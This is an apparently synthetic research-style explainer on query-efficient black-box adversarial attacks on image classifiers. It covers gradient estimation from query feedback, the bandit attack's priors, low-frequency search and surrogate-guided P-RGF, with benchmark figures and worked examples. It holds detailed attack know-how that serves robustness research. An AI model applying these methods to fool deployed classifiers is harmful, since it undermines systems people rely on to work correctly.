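# Black-box adversarial attacks that combine query feedback with surrogate gradients and other priors

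## What can an attacker learn from a model it can only query?

In a black-box adversarial attack, an attacker who cannot see inside a machine-learning model tries to make it misclassify an input. The attacker queries the model by sending it inputs, and uses the outputs to find a small change to the input that alters the model's decision. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Each query takes time and often costs money, so researchers judge these attacks largely by how many queries they need. One large family of attacks needs fewer queries because it combines the outputs with something the attacker knows beforehand, such as the gradients of a similar model.

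### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They could make every network they studied misclassify every image they tried, using changes so slight that a person would hardly notice them.

The modern definition of an adversarial example sets a numerical limit on how much the image can change. An image is a list of D numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The classifier computes a score for every class and picks the class with the highest score. If it correctly assigns an image x to class y, an adversarial example is another image x′ that it assigns to a different class and that satisfies ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation bound. In the ℓ∞ norm, ε limits the change to each number, so ε = 0.05 lets the attacker shift every colour value by up to 5%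 of its range. The ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can concentrate most of it in a few pixels. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier picks any wrong class, while a targeted attack is harder because the classifier must pick a class that the attacker chose in advance.

An attacker who holds the model can find such images by calculus. Let L(x, y) be a loss, a number that grows as the classifier becomes less confident in the true class y. Its gradient ∇L is the list of D partial derivatives, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method, repeats one update:

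xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + η·sₜ)

Here η is the step size, and sₜ is the gradient scaled to length one (for the ℓ2 norm) or the signs of its entries (for the ℓ∞ norm). The projection Π moves the result back to the nearest image within the perturbation bound. Although the "D" in PGD stands for "descent", the method increases the loss when the attack is untargeted. Its single-step ℓ∞ version is the fast gradient sign method. Since PGD rescales the gradient at every step, only the gradient's direction matters, and an attacker with a roughly correct direction can still make progress.

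White-box attacks use the target's own gradients, and their success rate is the usual reference point for black-box attacks. The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers produce a robust model by generating adversarial examples against it during training and teaching it to classify them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues tried an early version on handwritten digits to improve ordinary accuracy. Test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained without adversarial examples.

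### What the target gives away

In a black-box attack, the attacker can only query the target model, and each query consists of one input and the model's answer to it. In a score-based attack the target returns class probabilities, or the raw scores behind them. In a hard-label attack it returns only its top class. Attacks need far more queries when the answers contain less information. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reports targeted attacks with ε = 0.05 in the ℓ∞ norm on Inception-v3, a widely used classifier for the ImageNet photograph collection. The median attack took 11,550 queries with all the class probabilities, 49,624 with only the top class and its probability, and about 2.7 million with the label alone. According to the same paper, the image-recognition service Clarifai charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand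 queries in 2018, or $2,400 per million.

Researchers therefore set a query budget, often 10,000 per image, and count an attack as failed if it hasn't succeeded within that budget. The success rate is the share of images that the attack turns into adversarial examples within both the budget and the perturbation bound. Researchers commonly average the query count over successful attacks only, so an attack with a high failure rate can still have a low average.

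An attacker can also work without queries by running a white-box attack on a surrogate, a model whose gradients it can compute, and submitting the result to the target. This works to the extent that adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one model also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen transfer between networks with different designs, and even between networks trained on separate sets of images. But when they fed digits altered against one of six networks to the other five, the error rates ranged from 2% to 87%. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* that without query feedback, nothing corrects the attack when the surrogate's gradient leads to a region where the target still answers correctly.

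### The price of a gradient

Scores reveal slopes. Suppose the attacker queries the target at x and again at x + δv, where v is a direction of length one and δ is a small step. From the scores the attacker computes the loss at both points, and the finite difference

(L(x + δv, y) − L(x, y)) / δ ≈ v·∇L(x, y)

gives the directional derivative, the rate at which the loss changes along v. For a smooth loss the error shrinks in proportion to δ, but if δ is too small, rounding and noise in the scores swamp the difference. So two loss values buy one number about the gradient.

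The whole gradient consists of D such numbers, and D is large. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) did the count for Inception-v3 in *ZOO*, an early attack built on finite differences. The model's input has 299 × 299 pixels and three colour channels, or 268,203 numbers. Nudging each number once, with one shared query at the unaltered image, takes 268,204 queries. *ZOO* uses the more accurate two-sided difference, which needs a query on either side of the image for each number, or 536,406 in total. At Clarifai's price, the one-sided version costs about $640 per gradient, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step. *ZOO* makes fewer queries per step by updating only a few coordinates at a time and favouring the important ones.

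Random directions offer a better way out. The random gradient-free (RGF) estimate draws q random directions u₁, …, u_q, measures the slope along each, and averages:

ĝ = (1/q) · Σᵢ [(L(x + σuᵢ, y) − L(x, y)) / σ] · uᵢ

where σ is again a small step. Each term is a direction weighted by how steeply the loss rises along it. Directions that raise the loss enter with a plus sign, those that lower it with a minus sign, and the average tilts towards the true gradient. The cost is q + 1 queries, whatever the size of the image.

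Ilyas and colleagues introduced a variant called natural evolution strategies (NES) to black-box attacks on images. It draws each direction u from a Gaussian distribution and queries both x + σu and x − σu. Two other common attacks don't estimate a gradient. SimBA (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019, *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*) adds or subtracts one random direction from an orthonormal set and keeps the change if the probability of the true class falls. Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019, *Square Attack*) recolours a randomly placed square of the image and keeps the change if it brings the image closer to misclassification. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) still ranks Square Attack as state of the art among score-based attacks.

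### How good is a cheap estimate?

Not very, and the arithmetic is short enough to do in full. Let g be the true gradient, scaled to length one, and let the directions uᵢ be independent and uniform over all directions of length one. For a very small step σ, each term of the RGF estimate is (uᵢ·g)uᵢ. Its average value is g/D, so the estimate points the right way on average. The average squared length of ĝ, however, is (D + q − 1)/(qD²), far more than the 1/D² that a noiseless estimate would have. The share of the squared gradient that the estimate captures, after the best possible rescaling, is the squared average of ĝ·g divided by the average squared length:

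(1/D²) ÷ ((D + q − 1)/(qD²)) = q/(D + q − 1)

Cheng and colleagues give a more general theorem that reduces to this when the directions are uniform. With D = 268,203 and q = 50, the number of directions they use per estimate, the share is 0.019%. Its square root, about 0.014, is the typical cosine between the estimate and the true gradient, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. The cosine rises slowly with more queries, taking about 2,700 to reach 0.1 and about 89,000 to reach 0.5.

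A gradient estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is only 0.014 can still be enough to attack a classifier, partly because classifiers are easy to fool and partly because errors from fresh random directions largely cancel over many steps while the useful parts add up. If the gradient hardly changed direction along the way, a hundred steps at fifty queries each would do about as well as one estimate from 5,000 queries, which would have a cosine near 0.14.

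In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) measured how well an attack works when many of its gradient signs are wrong. They computed the true gradient signs for 1,000 random ImageNet images, which a black-box attacker could not do. They kept a randomly chosen share of the signs, replaced the rest with random ones, and used the result to take a single ℓ∞ step with ε = 0.05. When they kept only 20% of the signs, the classifier got more than 60% of the images wrong. About half of the random signs were also correct by chance, so around 60% of all signs matched, and the cosine between the altered sign pattern and the true one was about 0.2.

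This is encouraging for an attacker, but the experiment supplied the 20% directly, whereas an attacker has to obtain it from queries. By the formula above, random directions need roughly 11,000 queries to reach a cosine of 0.2 with the gradient. This gives only the scale, because the experiment compares signs and the formula compares full gradients. Taking many poor steps uses fewer queries than taking one good one, but it still uses many. In the same paper's tests, untargeted ℓ∞ attacks with NES on Inception-v3 used 1,735 queries on average when they succeeded, and 22.2% of attacks failed to succeed within 10,000 queries.

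### The limit without prior knowledge

If an imperfect estimate will do, the question becomes how to get the best one for the money. Ilyas and colleagues state this as the gradient estimation problem. Let g* = ∇L(x, y) be the true gradient. Using a limited number of loss queries, which may depend on earlier answers, find a vector ĝ of length one that maximises the expected inner product

E[ĝ·g*]

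The inner product ĝ·g* is the right quantity to maximise because a small step of length η along ĝ raises the loss by about η times that product.

Least squares, the classical way to estimate a gradient from the same query results, gains little over NES. If the k query directions are the rows of a matrix A and the measured slopes form a vector b, the attacker knows that Ag* = b, which is k equations in D unknowns, with k far smaller than D. Least squares picks the shortest vector that satisfies these equations, Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹b, while NES amounts to Aᵀb. The extra factor (AAᵀ)⁻¹ corrects for overlap between the query directions, but random directions barely overlap in a space this large. Two of them in 300,000 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.002. With the directions scaled to length about one, AAᵀ is therefore almost the identity matrix, and the two estimates nearly coincide.

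Ilyas and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − p, the gap between the two inner products is bounded by a term of order √((k/D)·log³(k/p))·‖g*‖², so it vanishes as k/D goes to zero. For k = 100 and D = 300,000, they compute a bound of 1.25‖g*‖², which adds no information because the gap can never exceed ‖g*‖². They therefore overstate the result when they call the bound informative at realistic sizes. The near-orthogonality of random directions is the better reason to believe the equivalence.

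Least squares is about as good as an estimator can be when the gradient could be any vector. Ilyas and colleagues cite a result that it has the smallest variance among estimators that fit the query answers exactly. *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) gives the geometric version. An attacker who has measured the slopes along q directions can do no better than the projection of the gradient onto the space those directions span, because the measurements contain no information about the rest of the gradient. For q random orthogonal directions, the projection captures q/D of the gradient's squared length on average, which is practically the same as the RGF estimate.

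An attacker might need fewer queries to estimate a gradient by using compressed sensing, a set of techniques for recovering a long signal from few measurements. These techniques require the signal to be sparse, with most of its weight on a few components. Ilyas and colleagues looked for sparsity in the gradients of 5,000 ImageNet images, using raw pixels, wavelets and principal components, but did not find enough to be useful. Gradients could still be sparse in some other representation, but an attacker would have to know that representation to use it.

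A better estimate from the same number of queries therefore has to come from a prior, which is information about the gradient that the attacker has before querying. (This argument doesn't apply to Square Attack, which never estimates a gradient, though its use of squares also relies on an assumption about how convolutional networks process images.) Some priors are available without extra work. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, as do successive steps of the same attack, and Ilyas and colleagues exploit this with a bandit algorithm. A surrogate's gradient is a stronger prior, provided the attacker can judge how far to trust it. Other attackers train a model in advance, either an attack model trained on surrogates or a generator that leaves fewer dimensions to search.

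## What do images and past gradients reveal about the next gradient?

The bandit attack by Ilyas and colleagues uses two priors that don't require a second model. They call the similarity between successive gradients the time-dependent prior, and the similarity between gradient values at neighbouring pixels the data-dependent prior.

### The last gradient as a guide to the next

Ilyas and colleagues ran NES attacks on 1,000 random ImageNet images and computed the true gradient at every step to see how quickly it changed. The cosine similarity between consecutive gradients was typically about 0.9. An attacker who knew the previous gradient exactly would therefore already know about 81% of the new one, measured by squared length. Estimating the gradient that closely from scratch on Inception-v3 would take about 217,000 queries, even with orthogonal directions.

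In practice the attacker has only an estimate of the previous gradient. If that estimate has a cosine of 0.1 with the previous gradient, it will have a cosine of about 0.09 with the new one. The time-dependent prior therefore preserves most of the information from earlier queries but adds no new information. It doesn't help at the start of an attack because there are no earlier queries.

Ilyas and colleagues found that successive gradients were significantly correlated even with ℓ2 steps of length 4.0, which is a typical size for the whole perturbation bound. Longer steps should weaken the prior, since the gradient has more room to turn, but they alone are unlikely to make it useless within the region where the attack has to stay.

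### Tiling

Photographs consist largely of smooth patches, which makes the gradient somewhat smooth too. In tiling, the attacker uses this smoothness by dividing the image into squares of k × k pixels and assuming that the gradient is constant within each square for each colour channel. The attacker then has to estimate only one number per square and channel, which reduces the dimension by a factor of k². With 6 × 6 tiles, the gradient for an Inception-v3 input shrinks from 268,203 numbers to about 7,500.

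The attacker loses any variation in the gradient within a tile. To measure this loss, Ilyas and colleagues took the true gradients of 5,000 ImageNet images, averaged each gradient over every tile, and enlarged the result to the original size. They computed the cosine similarity between the tiled and original gradients, which they describe as relatively high even for large tiles.

How high does it have to be? Call this cosine c. An RGF estimate from q random directions has a typical cosine of about √(q/D) with the true gradient when q is much smaller than D. If the attacker draws the directions from the tiled space instead, the figure becomes

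c · √(q / (D/k²)) = k·c · √(q/D)

Tiling therefore multiplies the quality of the estimate by k·c, so it helps whenever c is greater than 1/k, which is about 0.17 for 6-pixel tiles. A gradient of pure noise would be exactly at this break-even point, because averaging over tiles would keep 1/k² of its squared length. A gradient with very fine detail, such as one that changes sign from each pixel to the next, would average out to almost nothing, and tiling would make the attack worse. The quality of the estimate also cannot exceed c, however many queries the attack makes, because queries in the tiled space cannot recover what the tiles leave out.

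### The bandit attack, one round at a time

In each round of bandit optimisation, a player chooses an action and learns only the loss of that action. The losses may change between rounds. Ilyas and colleagues treat a guess at the gradient as the action and its negative inner product with the true gradient as the loss. The attacker can measure that inner product with a finite difference.

The attacker keeps a latent vector v between rounds as the current best guess at the gradient. With tiling, v has one entry for each channel of each tile, so the attacker enlarges it to the image's size before adding it to an image. A round has three parts.

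1. **Measure.** The attacker draws a random Gaussian direction u with typical length one and queries the target at x + ε(v + δu) and x + ε(v − δu). Here ε is a small probe length (not the perturbation bound) and δ sets how far the guesses stray from v. Using u and −u together is known as antithetic sampling. The two losses L₁ and L₂ give

   Δ = [(L₁ − L₂) / (δε)] · u

2. **Update the guess.** In an ℓ2 attack, the new vector is v + ηΔ, where η is a learning rate. In an ℓ∞ attack every entry of v has to stay between −1 and 1, so the attacker converts each entry to p = (v + 1)/2 and sets

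   p′ = p·exp(ηΔ) / [p·exp(ηΔ) + (1 − p)·exp(−ηΔ)]

   and then v′ = 2p′ − 1. If ηΔ is 0.5, an entry at 0.5 rises to 0.78, but an entry at 0.9 rises only to 0.96.

3. **Move the image.** The attacker takes a step of size h along v/‖v‖ for ℓ2 or along the signs of v for ℓ∞, and projects the result back into the perturbation bound.

The paper's pseudocode subtracts L₁ from L₂, which would turn v away from the gradient if followed literally. It also moves the image before updating v, which matters little because the rounds repeat.

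In a toy example, an attacker uses tiles two pixels wide on a grey image of four pixels in a row, each with value 0.5. The true gradient, unknown to the attacker, is (4, 2, −1, −3), and the loss at the image is 2. Earlier rounds left v = (1, 1), which enlarges to (1, 1, 1, 1) and has a cosine of only 0.18 with the gradient. The attacker draws u = (0.5, −0.5), with δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01.

The two guesses are (1.05, 0.95) and (0.95, 1.05). The attack enlarges each guess, scales it by 0.01 and adds it to the image, which gives losses of 2.025 and 2.015. Dividing the difference of 0.010 by δε = 0.001 gives 10, so Δ = (5, −5). With η = 0.1, the new guess is v = (1.5, 0.5), and its cosine with the gradient is 0.57. An ℓ2 step of length 0.1 then changes the pixels to about (0.567, 0.567, 0.522, 0.522) and raises the loss by about 0.31.

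The right-hand pixels moved the wrong way because v still has the wrong sign there. The result also depends on the random draw of u. If the attacker had drawn u = (0.5, 0.5), the update would have produced v = (1.1, 1.1), which points in the same direction as before.

In the ℓ2 version, v is in effect a running total of random-direction gradient estimates. As long as the loss is nearly linear over the small probe, v cancels out of L₁ − L₂, so each round adds a new estimate to the total. This is why the bandit attack can move the image after every two queries, whereas the NES attack in the same tests used 100 queries per step for ℓ∞ and 10 for ℓ2. If the gradient did not change, 560 rounds in 7,500 dimensions would give v a cosine of about 0.26 with the tiled gradient. NES starts over at each step, and 100 queries in the full space give its estimate a cosine of about 0.014 with the gradient.

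### How much each prior saves

Ilyas and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with 10,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 10,000 queries per image. The averages cover only successful attacks.

| Attack | ℓ∞: average queries | ℓ∞: failures | ℓ2: average queries | ℓ2: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 2,938 | 34.4% |
| Bandits, time prior only | 1,781 | 11.6% | 2,690 | 30.4% |
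| Bandits, time prior and tiling | 1,117 | 4.6% | 1,858 | 15.5% |

NES fails 4.8 times as often as the attack with both priors in ℓ∞ and 2.2 times as often in ℓ2, though the text of the paper gives the higher figures of six and three. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (Bhambri, Muku and colleagues, 2019) swaps the failure rates of the two norms, so readers who rely on it will attribute the easier ℓ∞ results to ℓ2.

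Most of the drop in failures comes from the time prior in ℓ∞ and from tiling in ℓ2. In ℓ∞, the failure rate falls by 17.6 percentage points, 10.6 from the time prior and 7 from tiling. In ℓ2, it falls by 18.9 points, 4 from the time prior and 14.9 from tiling. This split depends on adding the time prior first, because Ilyas and colleagues did not test tiling without it. The step from NES to bandits also changes how often the attack updates the image, so it is an imperfect measure of the time prior's effect.

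On the images that NES solved in ℓ∞, the time prior cut the average number of queries from 1,735 to 1,214, and both priors together cut it to 703. The average over all successful attacks rose slightly with the time prior, to 1,781, because the bandit attack also succeeds on harder images that NES gives up on.

The gains are less reliable on other classifiers. Ilyas and colleagues reused the settings they had tuned for Inception-v3 on ResNet-50 and VGG16. In ℓ∞, bandits with both priors did better than NES on both networks. In ℓ2, they failed almost as often as NES on ResNet-50 (9.7% against 10.1%) and more often on VGG16 (17.2% against 11.6%). Their average query count on VGG16 still looked much better than that of NES, at 594 against 1,244, because it leaves out the failures. Ilyas and colleagues nevertheless write that the method consistently outperforms NES. The VGG16 result could reflect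 reused tiles or step sizes that do not suit that network.

### Searching among low frequencies

Tiling is a crude way to keep only the smooth part of a gradient. A smoother alternative is the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses. It writes each colour channel of a d × d image as a sum of cosine waves:

X(i₁, i₂) = Σ V(j₁, j₂) · N(j₁)N(j₂) · cos[π(i₁ + ½)j₁/d] · cos[π(i₂ + ½)j₂/d]

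The sum runs over all pairs (j₁, j₂), with each index going from 0 to d − 1, and the factors N make the transform preserve lengths. A wave with index j completes j half-cycles across the image, so waves with small indices vary slowly and form broad patterns.

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, restrict the search to the lowest frequencies. They assign random numbers to the rd × rd coefficients with the smallest indices, set the others to zero, and transform back to pixels. The ratio r controls how many numbers are free to vary. At r = 1/8, a 224 × 224 image with three channels has 2,352 free numbers instead of 150,528.

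One experiment tested whether low frequencies hold more adversarial directions by adding random noise of a fixed length to 1,000 ImageNet images and counting how often ResNet-50 misclassified them. Unrestricted noise had the lowest success rate, and noise restricted to low frequencies at about r = 1/8 had the highest. The experiment involved no search, so the success rate directly measures how common adversarial directions are.

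Their explanation is that low frequencies carry most of the content that defines a natural image, so a network trained on photographs probably learns to respond to them. The noise test is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. As with tiling, if c is the cosine between the gradient and its low-frequency part, a random low-frequency direction typically changes the loss c/r times as much as an unrestricted one. Lowering r from 1 therefore helps as long as c falls proportionally less than r, and the best ratio is the one that maximizes c/r.

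If r is too small, there may be no adversarial example to find. Guo and colleagues tested this with the Carlini-Wagner attack, a white-box method that looks for the smallest change that works. At r = 1/8, it succeeded on every image, but the mean squared change was 2.5 times as large as without the restriction. Its success rate fell to 95.5% at r = 1/16 and to 56% at r = 1/32.

In query attacks, the restriction roughly halved the number of queries. For targeted NES attacks on ResNet-50, with r = 1/2 and a budget of 100,000 queries, it cut the median from 22,389 to 12,444 queries and raised the success rate from 94.7% to 98.6%. Guo and colleagues report a larger drop for the boundary attack, a hard-label method that starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. The median fell from 4,020 queries to 1,128, partly because their version uses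 one query per iteration and the original uses two. After adjusting for that difference, the median fell by a factor of about 1.8, the same as for NES.

### Is it the low frequencies or just the smaller space?

An attacker could also shrink the search space by keeping only high frequencies or a random selection. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) compared low, middle, high and random frequencies in white-box and transfer attacks on ImageNet models, keeping the same number of DCT components each time. Low frequencies always did best. This agrees with the formula for tiling. A randomly chosen subspace retains only its proportional share of the gradient, so the loss of gradient cancels the benefit of searching a smaller space.

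In the same experiments, the low-frequency restriction weakened a white-box attack on a cleanly trained network and didn't help attacks transfer between cleanly trained networks. This is compatible with the query savings that Guo and colleagues found on a cleanly trained ResNet-50. A white-box attacker already has the full gradient and can only lose by discarding part of it, whereas an attacker who relies on queries benefits from a smaller search space.

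Restricting changes to low frequencies often helped even white-box attacks against adversarially trained ImageNet models. Sharma and colleagues conclude that these models were about as vulnerable to low-frequency changes as undefended ones, and suggest that the training protected mainly against higher frequencies. They tested defences from a 2017 competition, so the finding may not apply to later ones.

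It didn't hold for CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 × 32 pixels and so have few frequencies that an attack can do without. White-box attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model succeeded 54.6% of the time with all frequencies, 46.4% with the lowest 16 × 16 components, and 26.5% with the lowest 4 × 4.

Smooth changes can also be easier to see. Sharma and colleagues found that, under an ℓ∞ bound of 16/255, low-frequency perturbations were visible when they kept 128 × 128 components or fewer, while unrestricted perturbations were not. An attack that needs few queries may therefore alter the image more noticeably than another attack with the same bound.

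### Smoothing in a recent attack

*How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) describes ECLIPSE, an attack that applies the smoothness prior after measuring the gradient instead of before. The attacker samples a small set of colour values in the image and estimates the slope at each by changing it and querying the target. A Gaussian blur is then applied to this sparse gradient, which spreads each estimate to the surrounding pixels. The attacker steps along the blurred gradient and keeps the new image if the score of the desired class rises. Like tiling, this assumes that neighbouring gradient values are similar, but it doesn't impose a fixed grid.

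Removing the blur from targeted attacks that made a classifier mistake cats for dogs raised the median from 8,125 queries to 12,870, so blurring saved 37%. ECLIPSE also uses a surrogate to choose which regions to sample, but this saved only 18%. The blur made the adversarial images much more resistant to JPEG compression, but also more visible to over half of the people surveyed.

In the same study, Square Attack and a low-frequency version of SimBA needed fewer queries than ECLIPSE, although Square Attack failed on 13 of 150 images. Panebianco and colleagues accept the extra queries in exchange for images that survive compression and evade an automatic detector.

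*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query-based attacks. Among score-based attacks without a surrogate, the best were Square Attack and SignHunter, which estimates the signs of the gradient. Attacks that also use a surrogate did better still. Smoothness helps the attacker choose which kinds of directions to try, but not whether to make a given patch lighter or darker. The attacker can use a surrogate's gradient to guess this for every pixel before the first query.

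## How should random queries be biased towards a surrogate's gradient?

Computing a surrogate's gradient requires no queries, but the gradient belongs to a different model, so the attacker has to balance it against the target's outputs. In 2019, Cheng and colleagues proposed doing this with prior-guided random gradient-free estimation (P-RGF), in which the attacker measures slopes along random directions that are tilted towards the surrogate's gradient. The tilt is stronger when the surrogate's gradient agrees more closely with the target's.

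### Tilting the directions

Let g be the target's gradient at the current image and v the surrogate's, both scaled to length one. Their cosine similarity α = v·g is the alignment. (If it is negative, the attacker uses −v instead.) P-RGF draws each query direction as

uᵢ = √λ·v + √(1 − λ)·rᵢ

To get rᵢ, the attacker draws a random vector, removes its component along v, and scales the rest to length one. The number λ is the share of each direction's squared length that lies along v. At λ = 1 every query goes along v, at λ = 0 none has a component along v, and λ = 1/D has the same effect on average as drawing directions uniformly. The attacker then proceeds as in ordinary RGF.

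The best λ is the one that brings the estimate ĝ closest to the true gradient. Cheng and colleagues measure the error as the expected squared distance between g and b·ĝ, where b is the best possible rescaling. The rescaling is harmless because PGD ignores the length of the gradient anyway. For very small probe steps, the error depends on the distribution of the directions only through the matrix C = E[uuᵀ], which describes how the sampling is spread over the space:

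error = 1 − (gᵀCg)² / [(1 − 1/q)·gᵀC²g + (1/q)·gᵀCg]

The numerator comes from the estimate's average, Cg, and the denominator is the estimate's average squared length. The fraction is the share of the squared gradient that the estimate captures. With uniform directions, C is I/D and the fraction reduces to q/(D + q − 1), as in ordinary RGF.

For the tilted directions, C = λvvᵀ + (1 − λ)/(D − 1)·(I − vvᵀ). This gives

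gᵀCg = λα² + (1 − λ)(1 − α²)/(D − 1)

gᵀC²g = λ²α² + (1 − λ)²(1 − α²)/(D − 1)²

so the error depends only on λ, α, q and D. Minimising it over λ gives three regimes:

- λ* = 0 if α² ≤ 1/(D + 2q − 2)
- λ* = (1 − α²)(α²(D + 2q − 2) − 1) / (2α²Dq − α⁴D(D + 2q − 2) − 1) in between
- λ* = 1 if α² ≥ (2q − 1)/(D + 2q − 2)

The surrogate's gradient alone captures a share α² of the true gradient's squared norm, and one random direction captures 1/D on average, so the surrogate's gradient captures about as much as α²D random queries. P-RGF ignores the surrogate's gradient when this number is below about 1 and relies on it entirely when the number is above about 2q − 1.

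### An example with Inception-v3

For Inception-v3, with D = 268,203 and q = 50, the lower threshold is α = 0.0019 and the upper one is α = 0.0192. The upper threshold corresponds to an angle of 88.9°, so by this criterion fifty random queries can be pointless even when the surrogate gradient is almost perpendicular to the true one.

At α = 0.01, between the thresholds, the formula gives λ* = 0.0132. Even this small value gives each direction a component of 0.115 along v, about sixty times that of a typical random direction. The estimates compare as follows.

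| Estimate at α = 0.01 | Share of squared gradient captured | Equivalent number of random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate gradient alone | 0.0100% | 27 |
| 50 random directions | 0.0186% | 50 |
| P-RGF with 50 tilted directions | 0.0213% | 57 |
| Projection onto the surrogate gradient and 49 random directions | 0.0283% | 76 |

P-RGF does slightly better than random queries or the surrogate's gradient alone. On its own, the surrogate's gradient is as useful as 27 random queries, but it adds only as much as seven when P-RGF mixes it into the query directions.

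### Where P-RGF loses information

The loss arises because P-RGF weights each random part rᵢ partly by the slope along v, which is unrelated to whether rᵢ points uphill. The slope along a tilted direction is √λ·α + √(1 − λ)·(rᵢ·g), where the first term is due to v and the second to rᵢ, and P-RGF multiplies the whole direction by this sum. In the example, the first term is about 0.0011 and the second is typically 0.0019, so the first adds considerable noise to the weight on rᵢ.

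The attacker can avoid it by measuring the slope along v separately and weighting every direction by its own slope. If the directions are perpendicular to each other, the result is the projection of g onto the space they span, the best possible estimate from those measurements. According to the 2021 convergence analysis by Cheng and colleagues, the projection onto v and q random directions captures on average

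α² + (1 − α²)·q/(D − 1)

The contributions of the surrogate and the random directions add up. P-RGF already needs the slope along v to estimate α, and v together with the tilted directions spans the same space as v and the random parts. So whenever P-RGF samples with λ below 1, an attacker could compute the gradient's projection onto that space without further queries.

Gradient averaging is a simpler method that comes close to the projection. The attacker makes an ordinary RGF estimate, scales it to length one, and adds it to v, weighting the estimate by 1 − μ and v by μ. The best μ is approximately α/(α + β), where β ≈ √(q/(D + q − 1)) is the typical cosine between the RGF estimate and the true gradient, so each vector's weight is proportional to its own cosine. In so many dimensions, a random estimate is nearly perpendicular to v, so the captured share is close to α² + β², or 0.0286% in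 the example with fifty random directions. The 2019 paper has this method in an appendix. The journal version, *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks Guided by a Transfer-based Prior* (Dong, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), gives it the same prominence as biased sampling, with an optimal coefficient for each method.

### Estimating the alignment

The formulas for λ* and μ* need α, which depends on the hidden gradient. Written with the unscaled gradient ∇L, the alignment is v·∇L / ‖∇L‖. The attacker gets the numerator from a finite difference along v. For the denominator, Cheng and colleagues measure the slopes along S = 10 uniformly random directions w₁, …, w₁₀. The squared slope along such a direction is ‖∇L‖²/D on average, so

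‖∇L‖ ≈ √[(D/S)·Σₛ (slope along wₛ)²]

Ten directions are enough because the attacker is estimating a single number. For a locally linear loss, the estimated length is typically off by about 22%. In the example above, misjudging α by that much makes P-RGF lose less than 1% of the share it captures. The length also changes slowly during an attack, so Cheng and colleagues re-estimate it only every ten steps, which adds about one query per step.

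Maheswaranathan, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Guided evolutionary strategies*, had independently proposed a similar search, though not for adversarial attacks. They had in mind problems such as meta-learning, where the true gradient is too expensive to compute but an approximate one is available. They draw random steps from a Gaussian distribution with covariance proportional to

Σ = (a/n)·I + ((1 − a)/k)·UUᵀ

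where n is the dimension and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the last k surrogate gradients. At a = 1 the search ignores the surrogate, and at a = 0 it never leaves the space of those k gradients. Lowering a reduces the variance of the estimate at the price of a bias, which Maheswaranathan and colleagues call safe. The average estimate is the true gradient multiplied by a matrix without negative eigenvalues, so it never points the wrong way.

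They also derive an optimal weight, which has three regimes. Let ρ be the length of the projection of g onto the surrogate's subspace. With one pair of queries, it is best to ignore the subspace if ρ is below √(k/n) and to search only inside it if ρ is above √((k + 4)/(n + 4)). For a single surrogate gradient on Inception-v3, these thresholds would be 0.0019 and 0.0043. The upper threshold is lower than in P-RGF with q = 50 because a single pair of random queries gives so little information.

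Maheswaranathan and colleagues set a to ½ in all their experiments instead of estimating ρ. They found that this worked well and left online estimation to future work. With one surrogate gradient, a = ½ corresponds to λ ≈ 0.5, a value that Cheng and colleagues included in their attack experiments.

### What P-RGF saves

Cheng and colleagues ran untargeted ℓ2 attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, q = 50 and a budget of 10,000 queries. The perturbation bound was √(0.001·D), or about 16.4 for Inception-v3. The table gives the mean number of queries over successful attacks. All success rates were between 96.5% and 100%, so failures distort these averages very little.

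| Attack | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGF | 1,309 | 749 | 673 |
| P-RGF, λ = 0.5 | 1,119 | 710 | 635 |
| P-RGF, λ = 0.05 | 1,021 | 624 | 511 |
| P-RGF, λ* | 745 | 331 | 265 |
| Gradient averaging, μ* | 735 | 320 | 250 |
| RGF with tiling | 910 | 372 | 429 |
| P-RGF with tiling, λ* | 649 | 250 | 232 |
| Gradient averaging with tiling, μ* | 644 | 239 | 240 |

In ℓ2 attacks, P-RGF with λ* needed 43% fewer queries than RGF on Inception-v3, 56% fewer on VGG-16 and 61% fewer on ResNet-50, which belongs to the same family as the surrogate. In ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 0.05, the savings fell to 37%, 40% and 49%, and P-RGF succeeded slightly less often than RGF on all three targets. The bandit attack with both of its priors averaged 874 queries on Inception-v3, 278 on VGG-16 and 512 on ResNet-50 in the ℓ2 tests. On VGG-16 it needed fewer queries than P-RGF without tiling, but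 its success rate was lower (94.9% against 99.6%).

The fixed values of λ did much worse than λ*. In the ℓ∞ tests, λ = 0.5 cut the success rate on Inception-v3 from 94.4% to 85.4% without saving any queries. This may be because a value that helps at one step can hurt at the next. In the worked example, at α = 0.01, directions with λ = 0.05 capture 0.0175% of the squared gradient and those with λ = 0.5 capture 0.0105%. Fifty unbiased directions would capture more than either.

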